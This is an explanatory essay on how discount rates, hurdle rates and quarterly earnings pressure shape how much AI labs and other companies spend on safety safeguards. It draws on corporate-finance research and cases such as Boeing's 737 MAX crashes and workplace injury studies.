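# How companies discount future AI harms when deciding what safety to buy now

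## How does a company put a present price on a future harm?

Discounting means counting money due later as worth less than the same amount today. Companies use it to compare projects whose costs and returns fall in different years, such as a factory or a drug trial. It also affects how much they spend to prevent harm, because they pay for precautions now, while the harm would come later, if at all.

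The question matters for frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Criminals already use AI systems for fraud and cyberattacks, and the labs warn of much larger harms. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If a lab spends little on preventing such harms, heavy discounting is one possible reason, but distinguishing it from other reasons takes some arithmetic.

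### What a safeguard costs

A safeguard is anything a company pays for to make AI harm less likely or smaller. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey written with guidance from more than 100 experts, lists several dozen. Some mainly take staff time. For example, a lab may hire a red team to act as attackers and search a model for ways to misuse it, or ask biologists to judge whether the model could help a novice build a weapon.

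Other safeguards use computing power. Filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers need it for as long as the product runs. Removing dangerous material from training data is also expensive, and mistakes can lower the quality of the data that remains. Safety research competes with other research for chips. It took about 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

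Safety measures can also reduce sales. Safety budgets don't include these lost sales, though they may be the largest cost of all. Training a model to suppress its knowledge of pathogens may make it less useful to a vaccine researcher. Confining an AI agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, limits the damage it can do but also the jobs it can do for paying customers. A lab that holds back a finished model for two more months of testing earns nothing from it in the meantime and, as Bengio and colleagues note, risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

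### Present value and the NPV rule

Suppose a company can earn 7 percent a year on its money and faces a certain loss of $10 million in ten years. *The Externality of Discounted Externalities* (Greenfield and Partnoy, 2025) calculates that the company should pay at most about $5 million today to avoid that loss. If avoiding it costs $6 million, the company does better to invest the $6 million, let it grow to nearly $12 million, pay for the loss and keep the rest. A company that could earn only 1 percent would pay up to about $9 million.

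The sum that a future loss is worth today is its present value:

PV = L / (1 + r)^t

The present value of a future loss is L / (1 + r)^t, where L is the loss, t is the number of years until it falls due, and r is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which the company marks down future gains and losses. Because the markdown compounds, a distant loss has a much smaller present value than a near one. At 7 percent, a $10 million loss has a present value of $9.35 million if it is due in one year, $5.1 million if it is due in ten, and about $11,500 if it is due in a hundred.

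A company's discount rate starts from its cost of capital, the return that its shareholders and lenders require. Investors require a higher return from a risky young firm than from an established one, so the young firm discounts future losses more heavily. Greenfield and Partnoy compare two companies that each expect to pay a $10 million court judgment in five years. The judgment has a present value of a little over $7 million for a mature company with a 7 percent discount rate, but only $2.7 million for a start-up with a 30 percent rate. The start-up would therefore take the same risk for a much smaller gain.

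Under the net present value (NPV) rule, a company approves a project only if the present value of its benefits exceeds that of its costs. Textbooks advise companies to discount at their cost of capital, but *Presidential Address* (Graham, 2022), a survey of finance chiefs, found that many set a hurdle rate, the minimum return they demand of a project, well above it. Whatever the rate, the rule is awkward to apply to a safeguard because the benefit is a loss that does not happen, so nobody can check afterwards whether the estimate was right.

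### A $100 million safeguard

Suppose a safeguard costs a frontier lab $100 million now and lowers the chance of a $10 billion harm by 2 percentage points, from 5 percent to 3 percent. For scale, $100 million is about one day of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts that spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. If we assume for now that the lab would have to pay for the entire harm, the safeguard's expected saving (the average over many such gambles) is 2 percent of $10 billion, or $200 million.

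If the harm were due tomorrow, the lab would get back two dollars for every dollar it spent. The $200 million is worth less today the further off the harm is, and the safeguard fails the NPV rule once that present value drops below $100 million. This happens when the harm is further away than the time money takes to double at the chosen rate, which is when (1 + r)^t exceeds 2.

| Discount rate | Value today if the harm is 1 year away | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | Passes the NPV rule if the harm is due within |
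|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $194m | $189m | $173m | $149m | $111m | about 23 years |
| 8% | $185m | $171m | $136m | $93m | $43m | about 9 years |
| 15% | $174m | $151m | $99m | $49m | $12m | about 5 years |
| 25% | $160m | $128m | $66m | $21m | $2m | about 3 years |

The discount rate matters more the further away the harm is. If the harm is a year or two away, the lab should buy the safety measure at every rate in the table, so the discount rate cannot justify a refusal. At ten years the decision depends on the rate, and at twenty the lowest and highest rates give present values that differ by a factor of nearly fifty.

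How soon the harm must come for a safeguard to be worth buying depends on how far the safeguard's value exceeds its cost. This safeguard is worth twice its cost before discounting. One with the same cost but worth only $110 million would fail at a 15 percent discount rate even if the harm were a year away, whereas one worth a hundred times its cost would pass at 25 percent with the harm 20 years away. High discount rates mostly rule out safeguards that are worth more than they cost, but not many times more.

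### Five quantities that can each lower spending

Bengio and colleagues write that companies have weaker incentives to invest in safety when harms are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace". Delay is a matter of discounting. Diffuse and untraceable harms are a different problem, since they let a company escape the bill however soon it arrives. Writing out the full condition for buying a safeguard keeps such things apart:

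p × s × L / (1 + r)^t > C

L is now the whole harm, p is how much the safeguard reduces the harm's probability, s is the share of the harm that the company itself would pay for, and C is the cost of the safeguard, including any sales lost to rivals. Safety spending can fall because of the discount rate, the expected date of the harm, its probability, the company's share of it, or the sales lost to rivals.

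When a lab turns down a safeguard, it is hard to tell from outside whether the lab uses a high discount rate or expects the harm to come late. The example's $200 million is worth $43 million today at 8 percent if the harm is 20 years away, and about the same at 17 percent if it is ten years away. A lab that plans around an average date will also undervalue its safeguards when the date is uncertain. Suppose a lab discounts at 15 percent and thinks the harm is equally likely to come in one year or in nineteen. The average is ten years, for which the table gives $49 million, but the average of the two present values is about $94 million, because the present value is much higher if the harm comes in one year.

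The probability estimate can rule out a safeguard even when the discount rate is very low. If the lab's engineers think the safeguard lowers the risk by one percentage point instead of two, it saves $100 million in expectation and is not worth buying at any discount rate above zero. If the catastrophe has never happened, no record can settle which estimate is better.

The private loss is the part of a harm that the company itself would pay for, through damages, fines, lost sales or lost value. The rest is external harm, which falls on people outside the company. If the company expected to pay $1 billion of the $10 billion, the safeguard would save it $20 million in expectation, which would not justify spending $100 million even at a discount rate of zero. The company's share would have to exceed half before the discount rate could matter here, and the law and the size of the company's assets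 both limit that share. In the opinion piece *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing contains little about the risks to people other than investors. A prospectus exists to inform investors, so this is weak evidence about Anthropic's priorities, but it fairly illustrates which losses ordinary financial reporting counts.

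Competitors affect the calculation in two ways. First, if testing delays a release and a competitor takes $100 million of profit in the meantime, the safeguard's total cost rises from $100 million to $200 million, and the lab breaks even only if it doesn't discount the future harm at all. Second, competitors affect how much harm a safeguard prevents. If a competitor would soon release an equally dangerous model, one lab's caution prevents less harm than it seems to. This doesn't change the lab's own legal exposure, but it matters to executives who care about the outcome for its own sake. Competitors can also multiply a safeguard's effect by copying it.

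### Too little by whose measure?

A company that applies the NPV rule correctly never spends too little by its own accounting. The lab that would pay for a tenth of the harm is right, from its shareholders' point of view, to refuse a safeguard that would prevent harm to the world worth twice its cost. The refusal is a failure only by a standard from outside the company.

Underprovision means spending too little on safeguards, so that another dollar would still prevent more than a dollar of expected harm to everyone. Companies usually address the likeliest failures first, so later dollars prevent less harm, and at some point further spending costs more than it saves. Some risk remains at that point, so neither a harmful accident nor a year without one proves whether a company spent too little.

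Pricing a future harm from society's standpoint requires a dollar value for the harm and a social discount rate, and people disagree about both. For deaths, economists use the value of a statistical life, which they infer from surveys or from how much money people accept in return for taking risks. If workers want an extra $1,000 to take on an additional 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, the implied value is $10 million, at the top of the $9–10 million range that Greenfield and Partnoy report from the literature.

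The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, illustrate the effect of discounting. Ten years earlier, the present value of the lives lost would have been about $1.7 billion at a discount rate of 7 percent, and Boeing would have spent at most that much to prevent the deaths. At 1 percent, the rate used for society, the present value would have been about $3.1 billion. The calculation assumes that Boeing would pay the full value of every life lost, so the difference comes only from discounting. A company can therefore spend too little on safety even when it bears the full cost of the harm.

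The size of that gap depends heavily on the 1 percent rate. Greenfield and Partnoy also cite a 7 percent base rate for US government projects. Using 7 percent for society and the roughly 10 percent they give as Boeing's cost of capital in 2024, the gap in their example shrinks to about $0.4 billion. They also cite Frank Ramsey and John Rawls, who argued against discounting future generations merely because they come later. A zero rate would widen the gap again.

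The choice of discount rate matters less for the worst AI harms. At $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. Even at a 7 percent rate, reducing the chance of that loss 50 years from now by one in a million is worth more than $2 billion today. Economists derive the value of a life from small risks to individuals, and it may not apply to the death of everyone. But even if the estimate were ten times too high, the $100 million safeguard would be worth more to society than its price.

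### How companies decide in practice

Companies do not always settle such questions by formal NPV analysis. In Graham's survey, 77 percent of large firms and 40 percent of small ones said they always or almost always used NPV to choose projects, but in many cases the calculation served to justify a choice managers had reached by other means. Many firms, especially small ones, rely on the payback rule, judging a project only by how soon it returns its outlay. A company that requires payback within three years treats the $100 million safeguard much as a company with a 25 percent discount rate would, even though it never sets a rate. Finance chiefs also told Graham that they considered only the first two years of their forecasts reliable, which leaves a harm expected in year six outside the plan.

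*The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms*, another study of finance chiefs, found that top managers rely heavily on their opinion of a divisional manager's abilities when they allocate money, and that they use divisional budgets and layers of approval. A safety team in such a company may get its budget because executives trust its leader, or because it had a similar budget last year.

Frontier labs have added procedures of their own. Bengio and colleagues describe internal panels that review new systems, and "if-then" commitments, under which a lab promises certain safeguards once a model reaches a given level of capability. At the highest level in OpenAI's framework, the company is to halt further development until its safeguards meet a set standard. These triggers depend on what a model can do, not on cost or date. The labs' frameworks also typically contain no explicit numerical limits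 on risk, so an outsider cannot use them to find the probabilities that an NPV calculation would need. Executives can still discount future harms when they choose the thresholds or decide how much to spend on meeting them.

Legal duties change the calculation more directly. The European Union's AI Act sets safety and transparency requirements for general-purpose models, and California's SB 53 requires incident reporting and transparency about safety frameworks. A lab subject to such a law must weigh the cost of complying against the penalty for not complying, which it may face years before the harm would occur.

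## What discount rates do companies use, and do they suit safeguards?

Companies rarely publish their discount rates, but their executives sometimes mention them to investors. In *Corporate Discount Rates*, Gormsen and Huber (2025) gathered such remarks from the quarterly conference calls that listed companies hold with financial analysts. Their research assistants read 74,000 paragraphs from calls between 2002 and 2021, and recorded a discount rate only if a manager stated it as the minimum return the company required.

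The software company Intuit is fairly typical. In early 2014 its managers put its cost of capital at 9 to 9.5 percent and its hurdle rate at 15 percent. A project returning 12 percent would have made Intuit's shareholders better off but fallen short of the hurdle rate.

Across 1,284 companies, the average discount rate was 15.7 percent, while companies put their cost of capital at an average of 8.4 percent. Much of this gap arises because many companies leave head-office costs out of a project's forecasts and demand a higher return to cover them. Where Gormsen and Huber could tell that a company had counted all such costs, the average rate was 11.5 percent, about 3 percentage points above the cost of capital. This smaller gap is probably the better estimate of how much companies really add to their cost of capital, though it comes from only 15 percent of the observations.

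Discount rates also change slowly. When a company's estimate of its cost of capital rises by 1 percentage point, its discount rate rises by only 0.25 points on average over three to four years. The discount rate does not change in the first two years, and it comes close to matching the increase only after more than ten. Some managers defend a fixed rate as a way to stop executives from expanding the company for its own sake.

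A frontier lab could therefore keep using a start-up's discount rate long after it had grown and could raise money more cheaply. At a 25 percent rate, the $100 million safeguard passes the NPV rule only if the harm would occur within about three years, compared with about seven years at 10 percent.

### What surveys found

Economists documented high hurdle rates long before researchers collected them from conference calls. In the autumn of 1990, Poterba and Summers surveyed the heads of large American companies for *A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies' Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates* (1995). The average hurdle rate was 12.2 percent after inflation. Inflation was then about 5 percent, so the companies required a return of nearly 18 percent before adjusting for inflation.

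In *Why do firms use high discount rates?*, Jagannathan, Matsa and colleagues (2016) matched finance chiefs' answers to their companies' financial data so they could calculate each company's cost of capital themselves. The 127 companies used an average discount rate of 15 percent, about twice their cost of capital. Yet about three quarters of the respondents said their discount rate was their cost of capital, according to Mante's digest of the study (2017).

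That answer casts some doubt on a more reassuring survey by the Association for Financial Professionals (AFP, 2026), in which 62 percent of organizations said they used their cost of capital as the hurdle rate and 38 percent set a higher one. Some of the 62 percent may be overestimating their cost of capital. The gap between hurdle rate and cost of capital was also smaller in a survey that CFO (2017), a trade publication, ran with Duke University, with medians of 12 percent and 9.8 percent.

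Venture capitalists, who finance young companies, require much higher returns. In *How do venture capitalists make decisions?*, Gompers, Gornall and Kaplan (2019) found that they required an average return of 31 percent a year, with early-stage investors requiring slightly more. Only 22 percent used net present value to judge investments, and 44 percent said they often went by gut feeling.

Investors can require a return of 31 percent without being very impatient, because part of that return compensates them for the risk that the company fails. If a start-up has a 12 percent chance of failing each year and investors get nothing when it fails, they must earn about 31 percent in the years it survives to average 15 percent. A lab that applied the same 31 percent to its safeguards would be discounting future harms partly because the lab might not exist when they occur.

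The table applies these rates to the $100 million safeguard, still assuming that the lab would pay for the entire harm.

| Source | Required return | Cost of capital | Safeguard passes at the required return if the harm is due within | At the cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poterba and Summers | about 18% | not given | 4 years | – |
| Jagannathan and colleagues | 15% | 8% | 5 years | 9 years |
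| CFO | 12% | 9.8% | 6 years | 7 years |
| Gormsen and Huber, all companies | 15.7% | 8.4% | 5 years | 9 years |
| Gormsen and Huber, all overhead counted | 11.5% | 8.4% | 6 years | 9 years |
| Gompers and colleagues, venture investors | 31% | not given | 2½ years | – |

For ordinary companies, using a discount rate above the cost of capital changes whether to buy a safeguard only if the harm is roughly five to nine years away. If the harm is nearer, the lab should buy the safeguard at either rate, and if it is further away, the lab would refuse it at either rate.

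### What AI labs disclose

No frontier lab appears to have disclosed a hurdle rate or payback rule, for safeguards or anything else. This is only weak evidence that the labs are unusually secretive, since 78 percent of the organizations in AFP's survey share even their cost of capital only with people who need to know it.

The nearest thing to a public discount rate is a payback estimate for computing hardware. SpaceX, which develops the Grok AI assistant, rents computing power to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. The data firm PitchBook took construction costs from a deleted passage in a draft of SpaceX's stock-market filing. It estimated that the company's newest chip clusters would pay for themselves in 2.2 months even if they had cost twice as much, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*. This is an outsider's estimate of one deal, and SpaceX may well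 approve projects with much slower returns.

If chips earn money that fast, a lab gives up a lot of revenue when it uses them for safety tests instead of customers. That lost revenue is part of the safeguard's cost. A lab that also raised its discount rate because chips are so profitable would be counting the lost revenue twice.

### One rate for every project

According to finance textbooks, companies should match the discount rate to the risk of each project, but most use a single rate for everything. *The WACC Fallacy* (Krüger, Landier and Thesmar, 2011) names this habit after the weighted average cost of capital. Using a single rate leads a company to overvalue projects riskier than its usual business and undervalue safer ones. The errors can be large, since a project that pays a dollar a year forever is worth $12.50 at 8 percent but $10 at 10 percent.

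Krüger and colleagues tested whether the habit affects real spending by studying American companies that operated in several industries between 1987 and 2007. They measured each industry's risk by its beta, the percentage by which its share prices tend to move when the whole stock market moves by 1 percent. Companies invested more in side divisions that were riskier than the main business, and less in safer ones. If companies used the right rate for each division, a side division's spending should not depend on how its beta compared with that of the main business.

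They also looked at takeovers. When the buyer had a lower beta than the target, and so was likely to overvalue it, the buyer's shares did worse on the announcement by about 0.8 percent of the buyer's value, or $16 million for an average deal. The mistake was less common where it would cost more, for example where the chief executive owned a large stake.

An older survey, on how companies discount tax deductions, is closer to the case of a safeguard. When a company buys a machine, it can deduct part of the price from its taxable profits each year for several years. These deductions are close to certain, so a company should discount them at nearly the rate on safe government debt. Summers (1986), in *Investment Incentives and the Discounting of Depreciation Allowances*, surveyed 200 large corporations and found that they typically discounted these deductions at about 15 percent, a rate suited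 to a risky venture.

A fast-growing AI company is likely to make the same mistake with safeguards. Its main business is very risky, so its company-wide rate is high. It may add a further premium, because companies with many opportunities can wait for the best ones. Jagannathan, Meier and Tarhan (2011) found in *The Cross-Section of Hurdle Rates for Capital Budgeting* that growth companies used higher hurdle rates than slower-growing ones even though their capital cost less. Waiting makes less sense for a safeguard than for a new product that the company can launch just as profitably next year, because the company remains exposed to the danger until the safeguard is in place.

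Companies can use more than one discount rate. *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) reports that since 2016 some of the largest energy companies have applied lower rates to renewable energy and other green divisions.

### The right rate for something that works like insurance

A safeguard pays off when things go badly, as fire insurance does. The standard way to turn this into a discount rate is the capital asset pricing model (CAPM), which 83 percent of the organizations in AFP's survey use to estimate what their shareholders require:

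r = r_f + β × λ

Here r is the return investors require, r_f is the risk-free rate (the return on safe government debt), β is the investment's beta, and λ is the return above r_f that investors expect from the stock market as a whole. Investors want a high return from an asset that falls when their other investments fall. They will accept a low return, even one below the risk-free rate, from an asset with a negative beta, which rises when the others fall, because it pays them when they most need the money.

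Suppose the risk-free rate is 4 percent and the market is expected to return 5 percentage points more. An AI company with a beta of 2 should discount its ordinary projects at 14 percent. If a safeguard has a beta of −0.4, its rate should be 4 − 0.4 × 5, or 2 percent. An expected saving of $200 million in ten years is then worth $164 million today. At the company's usual 14 percent, it is worth only $54 million, so the company would wrongly reject the safeguard if it cost $100 million.

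How low the discount rate should be depends on whether the harm would come when the stock market is down. House fires are terrible for the owners but have little to do with share prices, so the beta of fire insurance is close to zero. A lawsuit over one lab's faulty product would likewise be bad for the lab but have little to do with the wider market. A safeguard against it should therefore be discounted at the risk-free rate, which makes the saving in the example worth $135 million. A lower rate is justified only if the harm would also bring down the market, as an AI-assisted attack that shut down banks or power grids would.

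Some AI harms may have a positive beta. If an AI boom lifts the stock market and also puts AI into many more products, the damage from fraud and accidents will be largest when investors are richest. The right discount rate for preventing such damage is above the risk-free rate. With a beta of 0.5, the rate would be 6.5 percent and the safeguard would be worth $107 million, barely enough to justify buying it. The case for using a rate below the company's usual one is therefore much stronger than the case for going below the risk-free rate.

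These betas are guesses, since nobody can measure how share prices move with a catastrophe that has never happened. The CAPM also predicts stock returns poorly. The takeover results suggest that companies still lose money by ignoring differences in beta, but a lab cannot use those results to work out the beta of a safeguard.

### When the company is already bankrupt

The insurance argument is limited because shareholders gain nothing from a payoff that arrives after their company has gone bankrupt. They can lose only the value of their shares. Once that is gone, preventing a further $10 billion of damage helps the victims, and perhaps the company's lenders, but not the shareholders.

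This matters most in a market crash, which is when a safeguard is most valuable according to the insurance argument. Suppose the $10 billion harm is equally likely to come in a normal year or during a crash that has already bankrupted the lab. The safeguard then saves shareholders money only in the normal year, so its expected value to them falls from $200 million to $100 million. That equals its price, so at a positive discount rate, any delay before the benefit arrives makes it a bad investment. The remaining benefit comes when the market is doing well, so its beta is not negative and the argument for a very low rate no longer applies.

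Young companies are the most likely to fail before they have to compensate the people they harm. Greenfield and Partnoy give the example of electric scooter start-ups, which discount future injuries heavily, partly because they may not survive to pay for them. If such a company fails, an injured rider has nobody to sue.

### Did Boeing discount its crashes too heavily?

Discounting can lower safety spending even at a company that stays solvent. In the earlier example, Boeing would have spent up to $1.7 billion to avoid the two 737 MAX crashes, while society would have wanted it to spend up to $3.1 billion. Greenfield and Partnoy count the difference as a harm to outsiders in its own right, but they see the lower spending as rational for companies that must earn the returns investors demand.

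Under the CAPM, part of the gap between the company's valuation and society's appears to be an error. The 7 percent in the example is meant to represent a company's cost of capital, which reflects the risk of the whole business. If the cost of a crash is unrelated to the stock market, Boeing should discount it at the risk-free rate. At 4 percent, the lives lost would have had a present value of about $2.3 billion ten years earlier, which closes about two fifths of the gap. Boeing's shareholders should want that part corrected for their own sake, but the rest is a real disagreement between the company and society.

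Discounting may have had little to do with the actual crashes. Greenfield and Partnoy note that they eventually cost Boeing tens of billions of dollars. Even $20 billion, discounted at 15 percent for ten years, has a present value of $4.9 billion, more than society would have spent in their example. If Boeing's managers had seen the crashes coming, ordinary financial analysis would have justified fixing the aircraft. Some critics instead blame competitive pressure, which they say led Boeing to rush the design and skirt the usual certification process. The example shows how much discounting could matter, but is weak evidence that discounting led to the crashes.

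### Optimism and scarce attention

High hurdle rates may help companies correct for overoptimistic proposals. People who propose projects tend to promise too much, and Graham found that companies' internal forecasts are poorly calibrated. If managers regularly promise 15 percent on projects that earn 9, a company whose capital costs 9 percent is right to demand 15.

This defence works badly for safeguards. An executive who is too optimistic about a new model will probably also underestimate the chance that it does harm, and so the value of preventing that harm. A high discount rate then shrinks an estimate that was already too small. But a safety team that wants a larger budget has a reason to exaggerate the danger, and if it does, a high hurdle rate would happen to help.

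Companies don't seem to use high discount rates mainly to offset optimistic forecasts. Gormsen and Huber compared companies' discount rates with the returns those companies reported on 211 projects. When the discount rate was 1 percentage point higher, the return was 1.26 points higher on average. If high rates only offset inflated forecasts, the companies that used them would not have earned higher returns.

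A shortage of management and staff time better explains high discount-rate premiums. The companies with the highest premiums in the survey by Jagannathan, Matsa and colleagues had plenty of cash but too few managers and skilled staff to take on every profitable project. "Their time is also a scarce resource," Matsa says of chief executives and finance chiefs in Jessica Love's *Why Do Companies Turn Down Profitable Investments?* (2017). A frontier lab plausibly has the same problem, since an engineer who spends a month building a monitoring system cannot spend that month improving the next model.

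But a high discount rate is a crude way to save people's time, because it penalizes projects for how late their benefits arrive rather than how many staff they need. Suppose two safeguards need the same number of engineers, but one guards against a harm due next year and the other against a harm due in ten years. Raising the discount rate from 8 to 15 percent lowers the value of the first by 6 percent and the second by 47 percent. The lab would do better to put a price on its engineers' time and add it to the cost of each safeguard, without raising the discount rate.

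Some finance managers already handle risk in a similar way, by adjusting a project's forecasts instead of its discount rate. But in AFP's *Calibrate Your Hurdle Rate with the Latest Research on Cost of Capital* (2026), 48 percent of respondents said they raise the hurdle rate to reflect risk. This is at least cautious for a new product, but a company that raises the rate for a safeguard because the danger is uncertain will spend less on preventing that danger.

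## Does pressure for quarterly results reduce spending on safeguards?

A company can use the right discount rate and still decline to buy a worthwhile safeguard because its cost would hurt the current quarter's results. Giving up long-run value to improve this quarter's or this year's results is called short-termism, and executives of listed companies have long complained that the stock market forces them to do it.

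*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) showed that managers can have a reason to cut useful spending to raise this year's profit, even when investors see through the cuts. Many economists used to argue that a manager who cares about the share price has no reason to make such cuts, because investors will notice and the price will fall.

### How the pressure works

In Stein's model, investors cannot see what a company is worth, so they estimate it from its earnings. They cannot tell how much of a year's earnings will last and how much is luck, so when earnings rise, they raise their forecast for every later year by a fraction of the increase. Managers can therefore lift the share price by cutting spending that would have raised later earnings. They care about the current price because they may sell shares soon, the company may need to issue new ones, or a takeover may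 force them to sell.

Suppose shareholders require a 10 percent return, managers will sell 5 percent of their shares this year, and investors raise their yearly forecast by 20 cents for each extra dollar of earnings. Cutting a dollar of spending adds 20 cents a year to forecast earnings forever, which raises the company's market value by $2. Managers collect that gain only on the 5 percent they sell, so it is worth 10 cents to them, on top of the dollar saved. They also escape 5 percent of the later loss, because they will no longer own those shares. As a result they reject any spending that returns less than about 27 percent, although shareholders would want everything above 10. Stein's general formula is:

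1 + h = (1 + r) / (1 − π) × (1 + π × a / r)

Here h is the return managers demand on spending that investors cannot see, r is the return shareholders require, π is the fraction of their own shares that managers sell at today's price, and a is the fraction of an earnings increase that investors build into their forecasts. If managers sell no shares, h equals r.

Investors know that managers cut spending to raise reported earnings, so they mark those earnings down, and the share price ends up no higher. But if one manager stopped making the cuts, the company would report lower earnings than investors expected. Investors would mark those earnings down too and conclude that the business had weakened. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be better off if managers made no such cuts and investors expected none, but then any one manager could gain by making them.

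Unlike a high discount rate, this pressure does not have a compounding effect. Stein assumes that managers keep their remaining shares indefinitely, so in the example the pressure works like a surcharge of about 16 percent on the cost of a safeguard, whether the harm would come next year or in twenty years. At a 10 percent discount rate, the $100 million safeguard described earlier is worth buying if the harm is due within about seven years. The surcharge shortens that to a little under six.

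### Spending that investors cannot see

Stein expected managers to cut spending on client service rather than on a factory. Investors can easily see a company build a factory, but a year of better service is hard to see because the accounts record the expense as an ordinary operating cost.

Cuts to most safeguards are hard for outsiders to see. In a lab's accounts, a red team's salaries look like any other salaries, and a lab that moves chips from safety research to building its next model can report the same total for research and development. Outsiders also struggle to judge how much testing a model needs. If a lab shortens its tests by a month, they see the earlier revenue but not the extra risk.

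Stein describes a company that cut its investment in small technology firms after an accounting rule made those firms' losses count against its earnings. Analog Devices, a chip maker, made these investments through a subsidiary and kept the losses out of its own results until 1985. It invested $9.7 million this way in 1984, but only $4.5 million in 1986 and $6.1 million in 1987, while its in-house research budget kept growing. These figures come from one company, and Stein offers them only as suggestive.

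Publishing a safety budget would weaken the incentive to cut it if investors believed the safeguards protected the company's value. If the safeguards protected only outsiders, investors who saw the spending might well object to it. Stein's mechanism can therefore explain why a company neglects its own future losses, but a company has a simpler reason to neglect harm to outsiders, which is that it doesn't bear those losses.

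### Earnings targets and workplace injuries

John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shivaram Rajgopal surveyed about 400 finance executives for a paper published in 2005. Four in five said they would reduce discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, to meet an earnings target. According to Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2017), in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, 78 percent were willing to sacrifice some of the company's value for the sake of its reported earnings. The survey doesn't show how often executives do these things or how much value they give up.

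Workplace injuries are a closer comparison to AI safeguards, and American employers have to record them. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) matched injury records from individual workplaces with their parent companies' results. They focused on companies that exactly met or just beat analysts' forecasts, because earlier research had found that these companies often adjust their spending or accounts to reach the target. Their article *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017) reports a sample of 35,350 yearly workplace records from 868 companies.

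According to OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety*, about one worker in 24 was injured at companies that narrowly met their forecasts, compared with one in 27 elsewhere, a difference of roughly 12 percent. Injuries were also more common at these companies than at those that missed their forecasts, so financial weakness alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

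Injuries rose with heavier workloads and with unusual cuts in discretionary spending. Company accounts do not show how much of that spending was for safety, so Caskey and Ozel had to infer that companies cut safety training and supervision. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), they report that the link between earnings pressure and injuries was weaker in highly unionized industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in workers' compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Earnings pressure seems to harm safety most where injuries cost the company least, so it may also weaken safeguards against harms that fall mainly on outsiders.

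Analysts can also help safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at companies that more analysts followed, especially where internal governance was weak and unions were rare. Managers at these companies were also more likely to discuss safety on conference calls with investors. Analysts can set targets that tempt managers to cut corners and also ask questions that make doing so riskier. Whether they help safety at an AI lab depends largely on whether they know enough to ask about safeguards.

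### Reporting more often, or less

If quarterly targets cause short-termism, companies that report more often should invest less. Kraft and colleagues tested this on American companies between 1950 and 1970, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, and the American Stock Exchange pushed many of them to report more often. They identified 545 such cases and matched each with a company that already reported quarterly and was of similar size and in the same broad industry.

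After the change, yearly investment in buildings and equipment fell by 1.5 to 1.9 percent of total assets relative to the matched companies, and stayed lower for at least five years. The companies normally invested about 9 percent of their assets a year, according to *More Frequent Reports Hurt Firms, Shareholders*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business. The drop was therefore roughly a sixth to a fifth of their usual investment.

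Sales growth and the return on assets fell after companies began reporting more often, and the cuts came mainly in industries where investments take longest to pay off. This suggests that more frequent reports did not simply stop managers from wasting money. The result only partly fits Stein's model, because he expected managers to spare buildings and equipment. Kraft and colleagues suggest that investors can see such spending but cannot tell whether it is wise, and judge it too early by the next few quarters' earnings. A safeguard would fare even worse if investors judged it this way, because its success never shows up as higher earnings.

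A more recent change in Britain seems to have had no such effect. From 2007, listed companies had to publish statements between their half-yearly reports, and the regulator dropped the requirement in 2014. In *Consequences of More Frequent Reporting*, Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2019) compared companies that the rule forced to report more often with companies that had already done so by choice. Neither the start nor the end of the rule had any real effect on spending on equipment, research or intangible assets.

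Kraft and colleagues object that the British rule did not require financial figures, and that 94 percent of the companies forced to switch left out quarterly sales and earnings. Nallareddy and colleagues got the same result for companies that did give figures, but by 2010 only 8 percent of the full sample published both sales and earnings. The end of the rule was also a weak test, because by October 2016 only 45 companies, 9 percent of the sample, had stopped the extra reports.

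The British evidence therefore mainly shows that a quarterly commentary does little harm. The American evidence concerns full accounts, but it is more than fifty years old. *Frequent Reporting and Short-Termism*, a laboratory experiment, found that frequent reporting made decisions only modestly more short-term. A moderate effect seems more likely than none, though researchers have not measured the effect on safety spending.

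In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting American companies file one half-yearly report in place of three quarterly ones (*Semiannual Reporting*, 2026). Comments closed in July. Keep It Quarterly, a campaign against the change, says the SEC received more than 200,000 comments, 99 percent of them opposed (*200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'*, 2026). The plan was still a proposal on November 24, when Knowledge at Wharton published a group of professors' argument that the proposal overstates the benefits of the change and understates its harms (*How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?*, 2026).

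Letting companies report every six months might not relieve much of the pressure for quarterly results. Companies could still publish earnings and forecasts every three months, as Bloomberg Government's *SEC Unveils Plan to Let Companies Move to Semiannual Reports* (2026) points out, and analysts could still set targets. In Britain, most companies kept issuing quarterly reports after the requirement ended.

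### Slow research and record profits

Companies also avoid projects that take years to show results, regardless of how often they report earnings. Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams found in 2015 that drug companies ran far more trials for late-stage cancers than for early-stage ones. A trial usually has to show that a drug helps patients live longer, which takes less time when the patients would otherwise die soon. The bias against slow research was weaker for blood cancers, where regulators often accept an earlier sign of success. The economists estimated that American patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research.

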